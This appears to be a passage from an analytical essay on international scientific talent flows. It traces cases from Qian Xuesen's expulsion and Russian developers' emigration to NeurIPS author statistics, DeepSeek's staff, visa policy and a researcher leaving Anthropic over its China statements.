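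On 6 June 1950 FBI agents accused Qian Xuesen of attending Communist Party meetings in Pasadena years earlier. The army withdrew his security clearance, and two weeks later he announced he would resign from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). The immigration service ordered his deportation, but the government stopped him from leaving because officials wanted his technical knowledge to go out of date first. He spent five years under surveillance and could not leave Los Angeles County without permission. He was one of some 120 Chinese intellectuals whom the government kept in the country for years, according to Seton Hall University.

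The government lifted the ban in August 1955 in exchange for American pilots whom China had captured in the Korean War, according to Caltech. "I do not plan to come back," Qian said, according to the Nuclear Museum. He went on to lead the development of China's ballistic missiles and its space programme. Dan Kimball, a senior navy official who had tried to keep him in America, called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did". A 1999 congressional report maintained that Qian had been a spy, but his supporters say the report lacked evidence, according to Macmillan's *The American Promise*.

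Communist China's moral standing doesn't seem to have attracted Qian, since he was apparently ready to become an American just as the Communists took power. He left because American officials had ended his career in the United States, so his departure was closer to expulsion than to choice. Their treatment of him probably also changed his opinion of the country, so by the time he sailed he had a moral as well as a practical reason to work for its rival.

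His departure probably helped China more than it hurt the United States. The American army already had von Braun's team working on its missiles, while China had very few people with comparable experience. A state can therefore drive out someone it can replace fairly easily and still give a rival expertise that the rival could not have got otherwise.

### Russian developers after the invasion of Ukraine

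Many software developers left Russia after it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In *Digital Traces of Brain Drain*, Wachs (2022) used public profiles on GitHub, the largest website where programmers write software together, to estimate how many. He started with a dataset of where developers lived in February 2021, limited to people who had contributed code at least 100 times in the previous two years. In June and November 2022, he checked whether about 45,000 of these developers listed a different location on their profiles.

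Some developers would have moved even without a war, so Wachs compared Russia with ten countries in the region: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Serbia. He also looked at Ukraine and at Belarus, which had let Russian troops attack from its territory.

| Location in February 2021 | Developers | Listed a new country by June 2022 | Listed a new country by November 2022 | Gave no valid location in November 2022 |
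|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 15,543 | 7.4% | 11.1% | 13.2% |
| Belarus | 2,343 | 12.2% | 16.8% | 8.8% |
| Ukraine | 6,939 | 3.0% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| Ten comparison countries | 19,808 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

By November, Russian developers were about four times as likely as those in the comparison countries to list a new country. Many others had removed their location. Some had probably left too, while others may have stayed but worried that a Russian address would put off foreign clients. The figures for Belarus are harder to interpret because the government's response to the 2020 protests had already driven people out. Ukraine had banned most men of military age from leaving.

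The Russians who left had been more active than those who stayed, averaging 418 code contributions against 301, and had more collaborators in Russia, averaging 3.6 against 1.4. So Russia lost more talent than the number of departures suggests. Better developers may have been more likely to leave because they had more places to go, not because they had stronger consciences. Before the war, 43 percent of the leavers had worked on projects with people abroad, compared with 24 percent of those who stayed. Contacts also affected where people went, as they did for the academics who fled Germany. Leavers were far more likely than chance would predict to choose a country where they already had a collaborator.

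Wachs mentions moral opposition to the war, fear of conscription and the effects of sanctions as possible motives, but he cannot separate them with his data. The timing of the departures helps a little, because Russia ordered a partial mobilisation in September 2022, between his two later checks in June and November. The share of Russians listing a new country was 5.1 percentage points above the comparison countries in June and 8.3 points above in November, so about 60 percent of the extra departures had appeared before the mobilisation.

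Counting all the early leavers as moral objectors would be wrong. The invasion made a call-up more likely, and by common estimates about 90 percent of open-source contributors are men. Sanctions also began almost at once, and a freelancer in Moscow could lose foreign clients whatever he thought of the war. A better test would compare young men with women and with men too old to serve. If all three groups left at similar rates, conscription could not explain much of the exodus. GitHub profiles don't record age or sex, so Wachs could not make this comparison.

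The return of some emigrants to Russia suggests that many had left for practical reasons. Rehman (2025) writes in *The Battle for Brilliant Minds* that Russia has been very successful at bringing specialists back by offering draft deferments and cheap mortgages in return for help with military research. Someone who accepts those terms was probably avoiding the army rather than objecting to the war. But Rehman doesn't say how many returned, and those with the strongest objections would be the least likely to return.

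Rehman also writes that more than 100,000 Russian IT specialists left, and that the vast majority went to Central Asia or to neighbours such as Georgia and Armenia, largely because Western countries would not give them visas. The developers Wachs studied spread out much more, with 12 percent going to the United States, 9 percent to Germany, and about 16 percent to Georgia, Armenia and Kazakhstan combined. Very active developers like these probably found it easier than most IT workers to get a Western job and visa. If Rehman is right about the other IT workers, Western governments turned away many people who had already decided to leave Russia.

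### Where AI researchers train and work

The best figures on AI researchers come from NeurIPS, one of the field's most selective conferences. The American think tank MacroPolo recorded where authors at the 2019 and 2022 conferences had studied and worked. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) continues the series with more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 conference. These studies treat the country of a person's first degree as the country of origin. The table's 2019 figures come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025).

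| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, now working in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The early samples were much smaller (675 people in 2019), and Sheehan and Zhuang give slightly different figures for 2022, so differences of a few points may not mean much. But the trend is far too large to be due to sampling error.

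In 2022, 46 percent of all authors had trained in China and 57 percent of those worked there, so 26 percent had done both. In 2025 the shares were 57 and 69 percent, which raised the total to 39 percent. About half of this increase came from China training more of the world's researchers, and the rest came from a larger share of them staying. If the share who stayed had remained at 57 percent, the total would still have risen to about 32 percent. A change in people's opinion of either country could explain only the part of the increase that came from more researchers staying.

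The same arithmetic shows that China attracts few foreigners. Of all authors, 41 percent worked in China and about 39 percent had both trained and worked there, so fewer than one in twenty of those working in China had come from elsewhere. The United States employed 34 percent of all authors. Only 13 percent had taken their first degree there, and 89 percent of these had stayed, which accounts for less than 12 of the 34 percentage points. About two-thirds of the elite researchers working in America had therefore trained in another country.

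Researchers from other countries are the closest to neutral in choosing among the three, and far more of them choose the United States. Moral standing may be part of the reason, since many of them presumably prefer to live in a democracy. But most already speak English and few speak Chinese, and American companies pay more and have better chips, so a researcher who didn't care about politics would probably make the same choice.

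Carnegie found 30 researchers of Chinese origin in America for every researcher of American origin in China, compared with 46 in 2022. This ratio leaves out Chinese researchers who studied in America and went home, the people American officials worry about most. Newspapers have misreported it. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States, one had moved from the United States to China.

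Counts of conference papers probably understate America's position, because frontier laboratories have become more secretive and the people who build their most advanced models often can't publish. Google was the leading institution in the 2022 study, but Peking University had overtaken it by 2025. Google's researchers may have left or been outnumbered, or they may have stopped submitting papers.

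### Chinese researchers in America

Sheehan and Zhuang tracked the 100 people in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had a Chinese first degree and were working or studying at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three elsewhere. During those years the American government charged several Chinese researchers in cases that later collapsed. It also delayed many students' visas. Yet the share who stayed was close to the historical norm. According to CSET, nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in America up to 2018 stayed for at least five years.

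The ten who returned were unusually influential. One of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. Several American start-ups now build on Kimi because it is good and cheap. As with Qian, one person's return can matter far more than one would expect from the retention figures.

These 100 people had all chosen America by 2019. By 2025 many had jobs, homes and children there, so they would have needed a strong reason to leave. Students who haven't yet left China can stay much more easily. America kept most of the people it already had, but a smaller share of the next generation came.

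### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, surprised many people in January 2025 with a model close to the best American ones. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, by Johnston and Zegart (April 2025), reports on the careers of the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. Johnston and Zegart's June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with traceable affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

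Eighty of the authors had worked or studied in the United States, and most of them are now in China. Johnston and Zegart conclude that American institutions train researchers who then leave. This is true of these authors, but it is weak evidence of how often Chinese researchers go home, because the sample consists of people who wrote papers for a Chinese company, and those who stayed in America had little chance of being included. Sheehan and Zhuang chose their 100 people before knowing where they would end up, so their figure of ten returners is a much better guide.

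The DeepSeek figures are better evidence on replacement. A laboratory can now reach nearly the highest level with a staff that mostly never left China. The 80 authors with American experience have the most citations. That experience may still help, or the students who go to America may have been better to begin with. Either way, a Chinese company doesn't need to persuade many people to leave the United States.

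As of late 2026, the best Chinese models are only some months behind the best American ones. Stanford's AI Index, as reported by Fortune (2026), uses scores from people who compare chatbots' answers. By that measure, the leading American model was more than 300 points ahead in May 2023, but the American lead had nearly disappeared by March 2026. Some credit China's researchers and engineers, while American officials put more weight on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If the officials are right, China can partly make up for missing talent by copying, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. The remaining American lead may also come more from chips than from people, since export controls limit the chips Chinese laboratories can buy.

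### What researchers say about moving

*Skilled and Mobile* (2021), by Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues, reports the answers about emigration from the 2019 survey of machine learning researchers that also covered trust in companies and armies. Respondents most often cited professional opportunities as a consideration in choosing a country, followed by lifestyle and culture, then political climate. The United States was the most popular destination. These are stated preferences from before the pandemic and before China had laboratories near the frontier, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Respondents who cited political climate may have disapproved of a government's conduct or feared how it would treat them as foreigners.

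More recent accounts also give the work as the main reason for researchers' choices. MIT Technology Review (2024) quotes an explanation that elite researchers want to work at "the most cutting-edge and dynamic places". Ten years ago, a Chinese researcher who wanted to work at the frontier usually had to go abroad, but now she can do so in Beijing or Hangzhou. Researchers who have chosen China mention the strong job market, interesting work and living near their families. Some still think America has the better research environment, and complain of long hours at Chinese companies. Hardly any are reported to have said that one government was morally better than the other.

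People may keep such opinions to themselves, especially in China, where criticising the government is dangerous. Patriotism could also partly explain why more of them stay. But the job market alone could explain most of the change, since Chinese companies went from few frontier jobs to thousands.

### Visas, suspicion and recruitment offers

American policy has made it harder for Chinese researchers to come to the United States. In 2020, President Trump barred some Chinese graduate students in science and engineering. Carnegie names the tighter visa rules as a likely reason more Chinese researchers now stay in China. Damien Ma, who led the study, has called for the United States to repeal the order, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of his Washington Post article. Sheehan and Zhuang also describe customs officers searching Chinese researchers'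 phones and laptops. In a 2021 survey they cite, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the American government had racially profiled them.

A researcher could object to this treatment on moral grounds or simply find it frightening and inconvenient, and most researchers probably do both. Unlike a company, a state is often best known to foreign researchers through how it treats them, so an unfriendly visa system can lower its perceived moral legitimacy among the people it wants to recruit.

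The second Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 for each new H-1B visa, the main work visa for skilled foreigners, according to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026). The fee would make little difference to a company ready to pay a star researcher millions, but it might stop a university or a small start-up from hiring the person. The administration has also cut research funding, which matters most to young scientists who depend on grants.

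The 2025 conference data probably don't show the effect of these measures yet. IANS points out that most of the researchers in the study made their decisions about America several years earlier. A student who chose in 2026 to do a doctorate in China because of visa worries might not publish at NeurIPS until 2028 or later.

Rehman wants the United States to give green cards to foreigners who earn science doctorates there. He also favours banning American citizens from working for Chinese AI companies and imposing strict security checks on Chinese-born scientists. These proposals could work against each other, since people who expect the government to suspect them may not want its green card. Qian's case, which Rehman discusses, is a good argument for caution.

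China has tried to take advantage. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that over the past two years it has introduced a visa for scientists and offered lucrative research grants. Chinese scientists who return can receive large bonuses, and Stan notes that Chinese AI and chip companies are giving their engineers shares to keep them. South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) lists ten people who had arrived that year by July, including a Nobel laureate. The list doesn't count scientists who went the other way, and Carnegie's figures suggest that China's offers have so far attracted few foreigners.

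The European Union, France and Canada are also recruiting American scientists, according to Audioboom's *Jack Burnham, Manhattan Project Lessons for AI and US-China Talent Competition* (2025). Europe is a useful test of how well political freedom attracts researchers without money and computing power. Its democracies offer liberties much like America's, and many researchers probably think better of European governments than of the US government. Yet Europe keeps only 60 percent of the elite AI researchers it trains, while China keeps 69 percent, according to Carnegie's data. Since 2022, ETH Zurich and Oxford have both stopped ranking among the leading institutions. Any advantage Europe gets from its politics is too small to make up for having fewer frontier AI jobs.

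### Yao Shunyu and Anthropic's statements about China

Yao Shunyu, a physicist who studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and at Stanford, joined Anthropic in October 2024 and worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. (A different Yao Shunyu works at the Chinese company Tencent.) He resigned in September 2025 and joined Google DeepMind ten days later. He attributes about 40 percent of his decision to leave to Anthropic's "anti-china statements", especially a recent announcement that called China an "adversarial nation" (Yao, 2025, *My infant year as an AI researcher*). He thought most of his colleagues would also disagree with that description, but felt he could not stay.

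He wrote that the other 60 percent was more complicated and mostly involved confidential information. He also wanted experience of a second laboratory, and still recommended Anthropic to physicists entering the field. By his own estimate, then, the moral objection was less than half of the reason, and he might have left eventually anyway. But few researchers have said so precisely how much such an objection counted.

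Anthropic has moral reasons for its position. In a May 2026 policy paper, it warned that letting China catch up could lead to mass surveillance with AI, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn't want the US to help China with AI*. Its head of national security had argued for countering China before a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. A senator, or an engineer who wants democracies to stay ahead, may think better of the company for this, but Yao thought worse of it. He had no similar complaint about DeepMind, although it was about to start supplying the Pentagon.

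An employer can estimate what such a statement costs. Suppose it wants to hire from a group of 100 researchers, each of whom would accept $20,000 a year less to work for an employer they rate one point higher morally. The statement raises the employer's rating by one point among 60 of them and lowers it by three points among the other 40. The employer can then hire each of the 60 for $20,000 less, but has to pay each of the 40 an extra $60,000. If it needs all 100, its yearly costs rise by $1.2 million. If it has only 50 places, it can fill them from the 60 who approve and save money.

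For an American laboratory, the group that might take offence is large. In 2022, 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Carnegie found that the share had risen by 2025. Many of these researchers dislike the Chinese government and may agree with Anthropic, so we can't assume that they all react as Yao did. No one has published figures on whether Chinese researchers leave Anthropic, or turn down its offers, more often than others.

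Yao's objection led him to leave Anthropic for a direct rival. Almost none of the people known to have resigned from Google or OpenAI over military work went to a direct rival. Yao's move did not lose the United States a researcher, because his new employer is also American.
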